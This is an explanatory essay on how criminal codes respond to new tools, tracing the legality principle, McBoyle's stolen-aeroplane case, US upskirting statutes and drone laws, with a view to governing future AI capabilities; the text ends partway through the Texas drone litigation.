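# Tool-by-tool criminal legislation and what it predicts about governing future AI capabilities

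## How a criminal code meets a new tool

Tool-by-tool criminal legislation is the practice of amending a criminal code each time a new device or technique lets people do harm that the code does not clearly cover. Legislatures have responded this way to hidden cameras, drones, the sharing of private sexual pictures, and deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings of real people made or altered with AI. Each amendment is a patch meant to close a gap, meaning harmful conduct that existing offences either miss or cover too unclearly for a prosecutor to bring a case. The practice bears on AI policy because AI systems keep giving ordinary users new abilities, and nobody can list in advance which ones will need a law.

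An offence usually has two parts. One is the conduct, such as taking, entering or sending, often together with a circumstance such as the victim's lack of consent. The other is the fault element, the state of mind (intent, knowledge, sometimes recklessness) that the prosecution must prove. Both must match the wording of an offence in force on the day of the act. Drafters choose that wording with particular objects in mind, so gaps open if it isn't updated when those objects change.

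### Why courts do not simply fill the gap

Outside criminal law, judges often extend old rules to new things. A court that has decided who pays when a cart injures a pedestrian can apply the same reasoning to a car. Criminal courts have much less freedom to do this because of the legality principle, which forbids a state to punish people for an act that no law clearly made a crime when they did it.

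Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, contains this principle, and governments may not suspend it even in wartime. The *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), a digest of case law by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, draws two rules from it. A legislature may not apply a new offence to past acts, and a court may not read an existing offence expansively against the accused, for instance by analogy. The United States Constitution bars Congress and the state legislatures from passing retroactive criminal laws, as EBSCO's *Ex post facto laws* notes. That ban concerns legislatures, but the Supreme Court addressed retroactive reinterpretation by judges in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964). According to the commentary in Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*, a court violates due process if it unforeseeably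 enlarges a criminal statute and applies the enlarged version to past conduct.

As a result, a new offence that closes a gap in the law can never be used to punish people for exploiting that gap before the law changed, including those whose conduct prompted the change.

These bans go with strict construction, which means that judges read penal statutes narrowly and resolve any real doubt that remains about their meaning in favour of the accused. Lawyers usually justify this by saying that people should be able to find out beforehand what they can be imprisoned for, and that an elected legislature should decide what is a crime.

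The law can still adapt to some extent. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that statutes need some vagueness to "keep pace with changing circumstances", and that courts may clarify an offence case by case, so long as the result fits the essence of the offence and the accused could reasonably have foreseen it. On that basis it upheld the convictions of two British husbands for rape and attempted rape of their wives, although English law had traditionally exempted husbands. It has also held that a later, more detailed wording of a law does not necessarily mean the conduct was lawful before. An amendment is therefore only weak evidence of an earlier gap, and legislatures sometimes amend a code to remove a doubt or to show the public that they have acted.

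The fault element also limits courts. An older offence requires the state of mind that suited the older harm, and a judge cannot drop that requirement because a new misuse lacks it. How far human rights law enforces this limit is disputed. In *Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), the Grand Chamber, the European Court of Human Rights' largest formation, held that convicting a person without establishing a "mental link" to the crime breaches the legality principle. Turkish courts had sentenced an educator to seven and a half years for membership of a terrorist organisation. *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (Yeşil, 2026) recounts that they relied on his job, his phone contacts, a deposit of 2,000 lira in a bank that was then legal, and witnesses who described his role and code name, but never showed that he knew what the movement around him had become. Seven judges dissented from the legality finding,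 arguing that the sufficiency of the evidence was a fair-trial question and that the majority was retrying the case.

In related cases, Turkish courts had treated the mere use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, as membership of the organisation. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Evidence to Assumption* reports that the European court found breaches of the legality principle for 1,568 applicants in two judgments on such cases. Any offence that names a device carries the same danger, because it also covers innocent users if the prosecution has to prove only that the accused used the device.

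### The stolen aeroplane

The standard American example of these rules is a case about a stolen aeroplane. Phillips (1930) set out the government's evidence for the federal appeals court in *McBoyle v. United States*. According to that evidence, William McBoyle, who ran a commercial airport at Galena, Illinois, induced a pilot he employed to steal a Waco aeroplane from a company's field at Ottawa, Illinois, in October 1926. He changed its serial number from 256 to 249, painted over the alteration and sent the pilot towards Texas. The aeroplane got as far as Guymon, Oklahoma. McBoyle denied nearly all of this and said some coded telegrams were about liquor.

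Theft was a crime in Illinois whatever the thief took. The federal charge, under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, was instead for moving a stolen motor vehicle across state lines "knowing the same to have been stolen". The Act's definition of a motor vehicle covered automobiles, automobile trucks, automobile wagons, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle received three years in prison and a fine of $2,000.

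The appeals court upheld the conviction in August 1930. Phillips started from the dictionary and the Latin *vehiculum*, which can mean a ship as well as a carriage. An aeroplane propels itself, carries people and freight, and runs partly on the ground. McBoyle's lawyers cited *ejusdem generis*, the maxim that general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind as the items listed. Phillips answered that an aeroplane was of the same kind as a truck because it served the same purpose. He added that "automobile" already covered every motor vehicle on land except those on rails, so the closing phrase would be redundant unless it referred to something else. He read it to cover aeroplanes and motorboats.

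The Supreme Court reversed on 9 March 1931. Holmes (1931), in *McBoyle v. United States*, conceded that "vehicle" could etymologically include aircraft. But in everyday speech the word suggests a thing moving on land, and so did the list in the Act. Congress had also dealt with aircraft expressly elsewhere, including them in one tariff act and excluding them in another. Lawyers still cite the case for its principle of fair warning. Holmes admitted that a criminal is unlikely to consult the statute book before he steals, but held that the law should still warn the world "in language that the common world will understand". He added that judges should not extend a statute because the same policy seems to apply, or because they guess that Congress would have used broader words if it had considered the matter.

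Fair warning is a weak reason on these facts. A man who repaints a serial number almost certainly knows he is doing wrong. Nobody disputed that the Act required knowledge of the theft, and the jury found that he had it. The argument against guessing what Congress would have wanted is stronger, because it leaves Congress to decide what counts as a crime.

Congress amended the law fourteen years and six months after the ruling. In the meantime, it had passed a much broader law, the *National Stolen Property Act* (U.S. Congress, 1934), which covered moving any stolen "goods, wares, or merchandise" worth $5,000 or more between states. A sufficiently expensive aeroplane would seem to fit those words, but Congress still went on to name aircraft. Senator McCarran (1945), in *Aircraft. Amending act to punish transportation of stolen motor vehicles*, reported a bill to the Senate on 8 February 1945,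 and the President approved *An Act To amend the Act of October 29, 1919* (U.S. Congress, 1945) on 24 September. Its operative change was to insert "or aircraft" after "motor vehicle".

The drafters defined aircraft as any contrivance for flight "now known or hereafter invented", so the wording covers a drone built decades later. They made no similar provision for boats. When Congress recodified the federal criminal law in 1948, the revisers narrowed the old catch-all phrase to vehicles "designed for running on land" to match the Holmes opinion, as a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 18* explains. The offence did not cover motorboats, which Phillips had thought covered in 1930, until Congress added the word "vessel" on 9 March 2006, seventy-five years after *McBoyle*.

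### Four responses and one imaginary device

Suppose a company sells a "wallscope", a handheld pipe finder that uses reflected radio waves to show a moving outline of anything behind a wall. A man uses it to watch his neighbour undress. The local voyeurism offence applies to anyone who photographs or films a person in private without consent. He has done neither, because the wallscope stores nothing.

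The prosecutor can charge the man with an older, general crime. Harassment might fit, but suppose it requires repeated conduct that the accused knows will alarm the victim. This man watched once and meant her never to find out, so the prosecutor can prove neither the conduct nor the fault element. An older crime has the advantage of already being in force, but if the prosecutor has to stretch it to fit, a court may reverse the conviction, as happened to McBoyle's.

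The legislature can amend the voyeurism offence by adding "or observes with a through-wall imaging device". This creates a tool-specific offence, a crime defined by naming a device or technique. Such an offence is quick to draft and gives very clear warning. But if someone releases a phone app that produces the same outline from disturbances in a household router's signal, the courts have to decide whether a phone is a through-wall imaging device. To avoid passing a new act each time, the legislature might give a minister delegated power to extend the list of devices by regulation. The European Court of Human Rights allows criminal statutes to refer to other provisions in this way, provided that a person reading the two together can foresee what is criminal and that the second text does not widen the offence set out in the first.

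A third approach is to define the offence by the conduct, without naming a device. Such an offence, which many writers call technology-neutral, might punish anyone who knowingly and without consent obtains any representation of a person's body in a private place, by whatever means. This would cover both the wallscope and the app. It would also cover a firefighter searching a smoke-filled house, unless the drafter writes an exception or requires a guilty purpose. A legislature can also organise the whole field around a base offence, one general crime of intruding on private places, with heavier penalties if the offender acted for sexual gratification or passed the images on. Scholars dispute whether neutral wording lasts better in practice. Broad wording does not remove every gap. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *National Stolen Property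 Act*, the Supreme Court held that the general stolen-goods offence of 1934 did not cover unauthorised copies of a copyrighted work when the work itself had been lawfully obtained.

Finally, an upstream rule places a duty or ban on those who build or supply the tool. The state could license sales of the wallscope, or require its maker to blur human outlines. Such a rule can work before anyone suffers harm, and an inspector can watch one manufacturer instead of the police having to watch a million owners. It also has a small legal advantage, because the European Court of Human Rights expects people in business to take special care, and legal advice, in judging what the law forbids them. But an upstream rule burdens plumbers who only want to find pipes, and it does little about wallscopes made at home or ordered from abroad. In the case of vehicle theft, one purpose of a 1984 act, according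 to the U.S. Code, was to impede theft by providing for the identification of vehicles and their major replacement parts, a task that falls largely on manufacturers.

These responses can be combined, and a legislature that has tried one often adds another later.

### Measuring the lag

Lag is the time from a tool's first documented misuse to a law in force. Its start could be dated to that misuse or to official recognition, when a court, committee or minister acknowledges the problem. Its end could be dated to enactment, commencement (the date on which the provision starts to apply) or the first conviction. The aeroplane case shows how much the choice of dates can change the measured lag.

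| Counting from | Counting to | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| The theft, October 1926 | Enactment and commencement, 24 September 1945 | Almost 19 years |
| The Supreme Court ruling, 9 March 1931 | Enactment and commencement | 14 years 6 months |
| The Senate report, 8 February 1945 | Enactment and commencement | 7½ months |
| The theft, October 1926 | An early conviction, for a flight in December 1947 | 21 to 23 years |

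Every row is defensible. Someone arguing that Congress was slow will start in 1926, while someone defending it will start with the Senate report. The 1926 date is uncertain because it marks the theft in the case that reached the Supreme Court, and an earlier aeroplane theft would lengthen the lag. The date of first misuse always depends on who was keeping records, and the date of official recognition depends on which official is chosen.

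The closing dates also measure different things. Enactment marks the end of the legislative process. Commencement matters more to victims because, under the legality principle, the new offence cannot cover earlier acts. The two dates coincided in 1945 because the amendment had no delayed start, but a government may hold a provision back for months or years while it trains police or writes regulations. A first conviction shows that investigators and courts can use the law, though its timing also depends on chance. The conviction in the table, taken from an appeal before Judge Riddick, was of a man charged with flying a stolen aeroplane from Missouri to Tennessee. Others may have been convicted before him, which would shorten the interval.

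Such counts reflect a wider worry that legal scholars call the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the legislatures, agencies and courts that are supposed to govern it. The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still redirect it easily but does not know enough about its effects to say how. By the time the effects are plain, people and industries depend on it, and control is slow and expensive. Banning the wallscope at its launch would have meant guessing at its effects, while banning it ten years later would mean taking it away from every plumber in the country. *McBoyle* only partly fits the pacing problem, because aeroplanes were well known in 1919, as Holmes pointed out, and Congress simply never mentioned them. Most of the delay came after the omission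 was public knowledge, although Congress could have fixed it by adding two words.

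## Hidden cameras and upskirting in American states

Early American peeping-tom laws targeted people who looked through windows. The victims were usually undressing indoors, so drafters could define the crime by listing the rooms where people undress. Small cameras made that definition inadequate, because a man with a camera in a bag can photograph up a woman's skirt in a crowded shop. This practice, known as upskirting, exposed gaps in one state's laws after another.

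California's law already covered more than looking through windows. *State of Washington v. Sean Tyler Glas*, a Washington Supreme Court ruling available on FindLaw, quotes the older text, which punished anyone who looked "through a hole or opening", or used any instrument, to view the interior of a bathroom, changing room, tanning booth or similar private area. Its list of instruments ranged from periscopes to camcorders and was explicitly not exhaustive, so it would have covered a new kind of camera. But the word "interior" left a gap. In 1998 a man in Orange County followed several dozen women, trying to place a gym bag with a hidden video camera between their legs as they shopped or queued. Prosecutors concluded that the law did not cover this.

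The legislature responded by adding a second offence, which prohibited using a concealed camera to record "under or through the clothing" of another person. This offence also had weaknesses. It protected only an "identifiable" victim, although a picture taken from floor level may not show a face, and a defendant who held his phone in plain sight could argue that it was not "concealed".

### Washington and the word "place"

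Washington created its voyeurism offence in 1998, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESHB 1001* (2003). The offence covered anyone who, for sexual gratification, knowingly viewed, photographed or filmed a person without consent in a place where that person would have a reasonable expectation of privacy. A place qualified if a reasonable person would feel able to undress there in private, or could expect to be safe from "casual or hostile intrusion or surveillance".

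In April 1999 Sean Glas photographed up the skirts of two women at work in a shopping mall in Union Gap. One of them saw a flash and turned to find him crouching behind her. In July 2000 Richard Sorrells used a camcorder to film up the skirts of women and girls at a Seattle food festival. Trial judges convicted both men. An appeals court upheld Glas's conviction, reasoning that people in public keep their bodies private by wearing clothes.

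The state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed both convictions in September 2002. It reasoned mainly from grammar that a person is in a place but a part of her body is not, so what mattered was whether the room or building was private. The court added that people in a mall constantly glance at each other and cannot expect to be safe from "casual" surveillance. On this reading, it was a crime to hide a camera under a woman's desk in a private office but not to take the same picture in a shop.

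The judges also worried about the statute's constitutionality. The offence covered looking with the naked eye if the look was more than brief or casual. If a mall counted as a private place, a man who gazed with desire at someone in a restaurant or bar could be a criminal. The narrow reading excluded such conduct and so saved the statute from a challenge for overbreadth, the constitutional defect of a law that also punishes a substantial amount of protected speech.

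Lawyers on both sides told The Seattle Times (*'Upskirt' photographs deemed lewd but legal*, 2002) that the legislature would almost certainly change the law. It did so with no opposing votes, and the new text took effect on 12 May 2003, less than eight months after the ruling but four years after Glas took his pictures. The amendment protected "intimate areas", meaning parts of the body or underwear that a person covers with clothing and intends to keep from public view. It still required a reasonable expectation of privacy, but now "whether in a public or private place", so the public setting was no longer a defence. When Richard Burk appealed against a conviction for an upskirt photograph in a shop, he disputed the evidence that he had taken the picture and that the woman had not known or consented (Verellen, 2013, *State of Washington v. Richard G. Burk*).

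### *Commonwealth v. Robertson*

Massachusetts enacted its own offence in 2004, after Washington had repaired its law, and limited it to victims who were "nude or partially nude". As in Washington, the range of devices covered was not the problem. By the time the offence reached the state's highest court, its wording covered cameras, "cellular or other wireless communication" devices, computers and any other electronic device, which would include camera glasses.

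Botsford (2014) set out the prosecution's allegations in *Commonwealth vs. Michael Robertson*. On the morning of 11 August 2010, a passenger on a Boston trolley saw Robertson holding his phone at his waist, with the leg of the woman opposite on its screen. That afternoon, a second passenger saw him trying to photograph a woman's crotch, photographed him doing it and sent the pictures to the transit police. The next day, the police seated a female officer in a dress across from him. He pointed the phone at her crotch from two or three feet away for about a minute, with its recording light on, and her colleagues arrested him.

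Prosecutors first charged Robertson with the completed offence. They could not get enough access to the phone to see what it had captured, so in December 2011 they charged him with attempt instead. A municipal judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2012, and he took the question to the Supreme Judicial Court before any trial.

The prosecution had to prove that Robertson wilfully photographed or filmed someone who was nude or partially nude, that he meant to do it secretly, that the person neither knew nor consented, and that the person was "in such place and circumstance" as to have a reasonable expectation of privacy in not being "so photographed". Robertson disputed only the nudity and the expectation of privacy.

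The statute defined partial nudity as the "exposure" of the genitals, buttocks, pubic area or most of the female breast. Prosecutors argued that a camera under a skirt causes that exposure by making visible what clothes had hidden. Botsford answered that the offence protected "a person who is" partially nude, and that "is" describes the person's state, not what the picture shows. On that reading, a passenger in a skirt is not partially nude, whatever she has on underneath.

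That was enough to decide the case, but Botsford also dealt with privacy. Robertson argued that the victim had to be in a private place, which a trolley with security cameras was not. Prosecutors argued that the private place was the area under the skirt. Botsford rejected the prosecutors' reading without fully adopting Robertson's. She reasoned that "so" in "so photographed" referred back to photographing an undressed person. On her reading, the victim had to be undressed and in a place, "private or not", where she could expect that nobody would secretly photograph her in that state.

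*A Private Skirt in a Public Place*, a column in Justia Verdict, describes this as a ruling that the statute applied only in private places, which goes further than the opinion did. Botsford called it "eminently reasonable" for a woman on a trolley to expect that strangers will not photograph up her skirt, but the legislature had not made it a crime. Drafters had tied "reasonable expectation of privacy" to a location in Washington and to nudity in Massachusetts, so judges had less room to apply it to new conduct than the phrase alone would suggest.

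### Two days or three and a half years

The court ruled on 5 March 2014. WBUR's *‘Upskirt’ Photos Not Illegal, Mass. High Court Rules* reported that the House Speaker promised that day to make the statutes "conform with today's technology", although the statute already named phones. On 6 March a House committee used part of a budget request from the governor to produce a bill fixing the law, and both houses passed it, the Senate by 39 to 0, according to the bill history in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to unlawful sexual surveillance* (2014). The governor signed it on 7 March. Legislators had declared it an emergency law so that it would apply at once.

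The new text in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative to Unlawful Sexual Surveillance* covers anyone who secretly photographs a person's "sexual or other intimate parts" under or around clothing, when a reasonable person would believe those parts were not visible to the public. It applies to those parts "whether naked or covered by clothing or undergarments".

A bill with a similar fix had been in committee for more than thirteen months. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.648* would have replaced "another person who is nude or partially nude" with "an intimate area of another person", which it defined as certain body parts "whether naked or covered by undergarments". It kept the phrase "so photographed", but the phrase would then have referred to photographing an intimate area, so the bill would probably have covered upskirting on a trolley. The Senate referred it to the judiciary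 committee on 22 January 2013, and the House referred a companion bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act providing further protection from photographing, videotaping or electronically surveilling* (2013), the same day. The committee scheduled a hearing on S.648 for 7 May. The companion bill's sponsor had introduced a bill with almost the same title in the previous session, which went into a study order in July 2012, according to BillTrack50's *Providing further protection from photographing, videotaping or electronically surveilling*. A study order usually ends a bill's progress in Massachusetts. Both 2013 bills also went into study orders in June 2014, by which time the emergency law had made them largely unnecessary.

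The legislators had some excuse, because until March 2014 it was uncertain whether the law had a gap. Prosecutors believed that the 2004 offence covered upskirting, and the municipal judge had let their case proceed. But legislators can easily remove a doubt of this kind, and the court mentioned the two pending bills in a footnote.

The fix came two days after the ruling, more than thirteen months after the bills were referred, almost three years and seven months after Robertson's arrest, and more than nine years after the original drafting error. Others may have benefited from the delay. The transit police told WBUR that they had investigated 13 cases of secret photography in the previous three years, a number that must miss most incidents, since victims seldom know they have been photographed.

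The emergency clause put the law into effect immediately, but under the legality principle it could not apply to what Robertson did in August 2010.

### The new text in court

The first important test of the wording was the case of Valdeir Do Nascimento, who used his phone to film under the sundresses of two teenage girls on a ferry to Nantucket on 12 July 2015. The Appeals Court decided *Commonwealth v. Valdeir Aguiar Do Nascimento* (FindLaw) in June 2017. Do Nascimento conceded that the legislature had meant to cover public places, but argued that the wording did not. He claimed that no reasonable person would believe their clothed anatomy was invisible in public, so the offence could apply only in private.

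The court upheld his conviction. The amendment did not mention public or private places, and "when" in "when a reasonable person would believe" referred to a moment, with location only one factor. People do not give up all privacy in covered parts of their bodies by going out in public.

In a second case, a man hid his phone in a public bathroom in Dalton during a youth football game and recorded adults and children. The 2014 act had added a paragraph with a heavier penalty, up to five years in prison, for secretly filming a child's intimate parts "under or around the child's clothing". The trial judge could not make sense of those words for children who were using a toilet, and declared the paragraph too vague to enforce. Writing for the Supreme Judicial Court in *Commonwealth vs. Sam C. Wassilie*, Cypher (2019) restored the paragraph but applied its words literally. As a result, filming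 up a child's skirt could bring five years, while secretly filming a naked child fell under the older paragraph, with a maximum of two and a half. Cypher could not tell whether this was "by design or inadvertence", and left it to the legislature to correct.

It has not yet done so. Polito's *DA Shugrue Presses for Increased Penalties on 'Upskirting'* (2025) quotes Jeanne Kempthorne, who argued that appeal for the prosecution, calling the statute "truly badly drafted". She had filed a correcting bill in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The latest, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act updating and clarifying the statute relating to “upskirting”* (2025), would base the penalty on the victim's age, whether or not the victim was clothed. It went into a study order in March 2026. The legislature took two days to close the gap that had freed a man and made the national news, but it has left the sentencing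 anomaly in place for more than twelve years.

### Texas and the opposite mistake

Outside bathrooms and private dressing rooms, which had their own provision, Texas made it a crime to photograph or record anyone without consent and "with intent to arouse or gratify the sexual desire of any person". The offence required neither nudity nor a private place, so it would easily have covered Glas and Robertson.

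Police arrested Ronald Thompson in 2011 after parents complained that he was photographing children underwater at Sea World. His camera held 73 pictures of children in swimsuits, according to Justia Verdict's *Click Away* (2014), and prosecutors charged him with 26 counts. He challenged the statute itself before trial. On 17 September 2014, six months after *Robertson*, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals voted eight to one to strike down the ban on taking such pictures.

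Keller (2014), in *Ex parte Ronald Thompson*, reasoned that photographs are expression and that taking one deserves the same protection as the picture itself. The state argued that the requirement of sexual intent took the conduct outside free speech. Keller thought this requirement made the statute harder to defend, because sexual thoughts are lawful and a statute that permits a photograph taken for one reason but punishes the same photograph taken for another regulates thought. This triggered strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. Keller accepted that privacy is a compelling interest when someone photographs a person at home or up a skirt. But the provision did not mention privacy, and it would also have covered an entertainment reporter who photographed an attractive celebrity in the street. Keller therefore also found it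 overbroad.

To save the statute, the state had argued that everyone who goes out in public consents to pictures of what they openly show, which would limit the offence to cases such as upskirting. Keller rejected this argument because the penal code defined consent as "assent in fact" and few people think about cameras when they leave the house. She added that legislatures would have less reason to draft carefully if courts rewrote overbroad statutes to save them.

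The references to nudity and private places that failed in Massachusetts and Washington described the wrong poorly, but they had kept ordinary photography out of the offence. Texas had relied on sexual motive alone to do this. Rhode Island had avoided Texas's mistake ten years earlier. The case of a man accused of using his phone to photograph up a woman's skirt prompted a bill there that would have banned taking pictures of people, even in public, if the purpose was "arousing" or "degrading". Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it, after objections described in the ACLU of Rhode Island's *Video Voyeurism* (2004).

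Striking down a law can do more damage than never having had one. Johnson-Liu (2014), in *Part of another criminal statute crumbles under First Amendment scrutiny*, warned her fellow Texas prosecutors that until the legislature acted, they had no valid offence to charge for taking upskirt pictures in public, or even for some photography through the windows of a home. Past convictions were also in danger, and correcting the statute later could not save them. One man had pleaded guilty under the provision in 2012 and received two years. He had been on probation for an earlier crime, and John T. Floyd Law Firm's *Unconstitutional, Void Offense Cannot be Used to Violate Probation* (2017) discusses what the ruling meant for him.

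Keller had suggested narrower wording, such as requiring an intent to invade the victim's privacy or specifically banning photographs taken underneath clothing. The Texas legislature rewrote the offence in 2015. It now requires an intent to invade privacy and, outside bathrooms and changing rooms, protects intimate areas that the victim reasonably expects to be hidden from public view.

### What legislatures copied

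In September 2006 Bell, Hemmens and Steiner published a survey of 47 American voyeurism statutes, state and federal. Of these, 31 required an invasion of privacy. They warned that if courts found no privacy in public places, as several had, many of those 31 might not cover upskirting. They also warned, eight years before *Thompson*, that a statute drafted too broadly might not survive in court.

Their figure of 31 is better read as an upper limit on the number of gaps, because it includes laws that define privacy to cover public places. The federal Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2004 is one such law. The Register (2004) reported that its sponsors were responding to the growing number of covert pictures on pornographic websites, which camera phones had made easier to take. The act requires a reasonable expectation of privacy, which a person has wherever a reasonable person would believe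 that the private area was not visible to the public. It does not require a sexual motive, and Johnson-Liu recommended it as a model for Texas. However, it applies only in the special maritime and territorial jurisdiction of the United States, which includes military bases and many national parks but not a Boston trolley or a Texas water park.

Some of the wording plainly travelled between legislatures.

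| Law | What the camera records | Condition on privacy or place |
|---|---|---|
| California, after the 1998 incidents | "under or through the clothing" of an identifiable person | Circumstances with a reasonable expectation of privacy |
| Florida | "under or through the clothing" | None in this clause |
| New York | "sexual or other intimate parts" under clothing | None in this clause |
| Washington, 2003 | "intimate areas" | Reasonable expectation of privacy, in a public or private place |
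| Federal act, 2004 | Private parts, naked or in underwear | Reasonable belief that they are not visible to the public, in a public or private place |
| Massachusetts, 2014 | "sexual or other intimate parts" under or around clothing | Reasonable belief that they are not visible to the public |

Florida's clause repeats California's almost word for word, but it covers any "imaging device" and doesn't require the victim to be identifiable, so someone had improved the text before Florida adopted it. Massachusetts seems to have combined the noun in New York's statute, which Botsford had quoted in a footnote two days earlier, with the federal test of visibility. It left out the federal words stating that the offence applies in both public and private places, and Do Nascimento based his appeal on that omission. Maryland, Nevada and Oklahoma have words similar to the federal ones, as the Appeals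 Court noted in the ferry case.

Legislatures were much slower to learn from each other when nothing had gone wrong at home. California had shown the flaw in a room-based offence by 1998 and Washington in 2002, yet Massachusetts enacted a version of that offence in 2004. Most states still had no statute that fitted upskirting in October 2012, according to Justia Verdict's *i see london i see france*. In July 2016, fourteen years after *Glas*, a divided Georgia Court of Appeals held that a man who had admitted filming up a woman's skirt in a grocery store had broken no law. The Georgia offence applied only in a "private place and out of public view" (Kearl 2016, *Upskirt Recordings Ruled Legal in Georgia*), and the judges disagreed about the meaning of "place". England and Wales did not create a specific upskirting offence until 2019.

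News & Review's *Watching gets a price* reports that Senator Barbara Cegavske needed three attempts to pass a video voyeurism law in Nevada. When she first tried, in 2001, the only abuses she could cite were vague stories about motel operators and apartment managers with hidden cameras, some of them close to urban legend.

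## Drones and smart glasses

The upskirting statutes failed because of how they described the place, the victim or the offender's motive, not because they left out a kind of camera. Drones and smart glasses are a harder test of whether a new device creates a gap in the law, because each changes what a camera can do. A drone can carry a camera over a fence or up to a tenth-floor window, and smart glasses put one on a person's face, where bystanders may not recognise it. Legislators have written bills that name these devices, some of which addressed a real gap while others banned what was already a crime.

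### California's open-ended clause

California's peeping offence, in the first paragraph of section 647(j) of the state's Penal Code, applies to anyone who views the interior of a bedroom or similar private area "by means of any instrumentality", intending to invade the privacy of someone inside. Its list of instruments is open-ended, so the offence needed no amendment to cover a man who uses a camera drone to watch someone through a bedroom window.

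In December 2012 Senator Alex Padilla nevertheless introduced SB 15, which came to include clauses naming drones in this offence and in the state's eavesdropping offence. *SB 15* (2013), the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis of the bill, doubted that these clauses would change anything. It reasoned that eavesdropping with an electronic recording device was already a crime, whether or not a drone carried the device. It found the same circularity in a clause that required police to get a warrant for using a drone "under circumstances where a search warrant is required". The Senate passed the bill by 38 votes to 1, but it died in the Assembly.

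Six years later, the legislature made the change to section 647(j) through AB 1129, which added electronic devices and unmanned aircraft systems to the list of examples (Plural Policy, *AB 1129*, 2019). Nobody in either house voted against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 11 October 2019. Other sponsors had openly acknowledged that they were restating existing law. California Assembly Democrats (2016) described an earlier bill, AB 2320, as clarifying that nobody may use drones "in the conduct of activities already unlawful in California".

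The offence already covered drones, but an amendment like this does little harm, and it may help a police officer who has to decide on the spot whether flying a drone up to a window is a crime. However, the legislators kept the word "interior", which is the word most likely to get a drone user acquitted. Drones are new mainly because their owners can look down into a walled garden or onto a roof terrace, and a defendant could argue that neither has an interior.

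Section 647(j) also shows how a measured lag can be misleading. Almost seven years passed between Padilla's bill and Newsom's signature, but the section protected people in their bedrooms throughout that time.

### Trespass from the air

Drones exposed a clearer gap in California's civil law, under which victims sue for damages. Section 1708.8 of the Civil Code made people liable for "physical" invasion of privacy if they entered someone's land to photograph or record private or family activity. They were liable for "constructive" invasion if they did the same from outside with a "visual or auditory enhancing device". A photographer who flew a drone with an ordinary camera over a garden had arguably done neither, because he had not entered the land and his lens did not enhance anything.

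The legislature fixed this twice. In 2014 it extended constructive invasion to the use of "any device" (Siegal, *Calif. Gov Signs Privacy Bill To Block Drone Snooping*, 2014). In 2015 it defined entering land to include entering the airspace above it (California Senate, *AB 856*, 2015). The sponsor of the second bill told the Associated Press that paparazzi were using drones to photograph celebrities. The 2014 wording probably covered most of those flights already, since it does not require a trespass. It also applies to smart glasses, which few legislators were likely thinking of when they debated drones.

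Governor Jerry Brown signed both bills but vetoed four other drone bills in 2015. The first he vetoed, SB 142, would have made it a trespass to fly below 350 feet over private land without permission, even if the flight invaded nobody's privacy. Brown objected in *SB 142* (2015) that the bill could expose hobbyists and federally approved commercial users to "burdensome litigation".

The other three, all by Senator Ted Gaines, would have created criminal offences. According to Government Technology, SB 168 would have set penalties of up to six months in jail and a $5,000 fine for flying a drone near a wildfire, SB 170 would have made it a misdemeanour to fly one over a state prison, and SB 271 would have made it an infraction to fly one low over a public school during school hours. Brown vetoed them on 3 October (LegiScan, *SB 168*, 2015), although SB 168 and SB 271 had passed their final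 votes without opposition.

He vetoed them and six other bills in a single message, reproduced in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 271* (2015). He wrote that each bill created a new crime, most by relabelling conduct that the law already banned. California's criminal code had grown to more than 5,000 provisions while its jail and prison populations "exploded", and he thought adding more would complicate the law without enough benefit. Gaines told LAist that the veto was a mistake. He said that five hobby drones had led the state's firefighters to call off air support at a recent fire in the Cajon Pass, and that the fire had crossed a freeway and burned 15 cars.

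Brown's reason fits some of these bills better than others. Interfering with firefighters was already a crime, so SB 168 would mainly have raised the penalty for one way of doing it. SB 271 would, among other things, have banned photographing a school by drone during school hours without the principal's permission. The only state offences that the Senate's analysts listed as existing law concerned wiretapping and eavesdropping, which do not cover silent photographs, so this ban would not have duplicated them.

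The legislature later passed laws on two of the three subjects. NACDL's *DDIC*, a list of drone laws kept by an association of criminal defence lawyers, includes a ban on flying over prisons and jails. It also includes SB 807, which protects emergency crews from lawsuits if they damage a drone that is in their way. SB 807 added the same Civil Code section and Government Code chapter that SB 168 had proposed, but not the new crime.

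### Texas and the view from above

A 2013 Texas law makes it a crime to use an unmanned aircraft to capture an image of a person or of privately owned land "with the intent to conduct surveillance". The offence does not require nudity, a private room or a sexual motive, so it covers a garden, which the word "interior" in California's law may exclude. It does not cover someone who takes the same picture from a ladder or a helicopter.

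Because the offence was so broad, it had many exceptions. Willett (2024), in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*, counted at least 21, including ones for the police, professors and students with an academic purpose, drones flying below eight feet, and pictures of people on public property. Journalists had no exception. Separate provisions banned low flights over prisons, sports venues and critical infrastructure such as refineries.

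Two press associations and a freelance reporter, Joseph Pappalardo, challenged the law in federal court. Pappalardo had stopped using his drone in Texas after an employer told him it would not pay for his defence, and he missed the chance to take aerial pictures for stories on Hurricane Harvey. In 2018 a photographer flew a drone near an apartment fire in San Marcos, and a police officer told him that he had broken state law and would break it again if he published the pictures. The Dallas Morning News barred its photographers from using drones.

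There was much less evidence of the law being used against voyeurs. The state police had issued a few warnings and citations to drone operators but had never arrested anyone under the law. The district attorney of Hays County had brought at least one prosecution, against a man who, counsel told the court, had secretly photographed his neighbour. It ended in a deferred disposition, which usually spares the defendant a final conviction. The evidence came from the state police and one county, so prosecutors elsewhere may have used the law more.

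District Judge Robert Pitman ruled for the photographers in March 2022. He held that taking photographs with a drone deserves as much free-speech protection as the photographs, according to the Texas Association of Broadcasters' *Fifth Circuit Ct. of Appeals Overturns Lower Ct. Ruling* (2023). Keller had reasoned the same way when she struck down the state's ban on sexually motivated photography.

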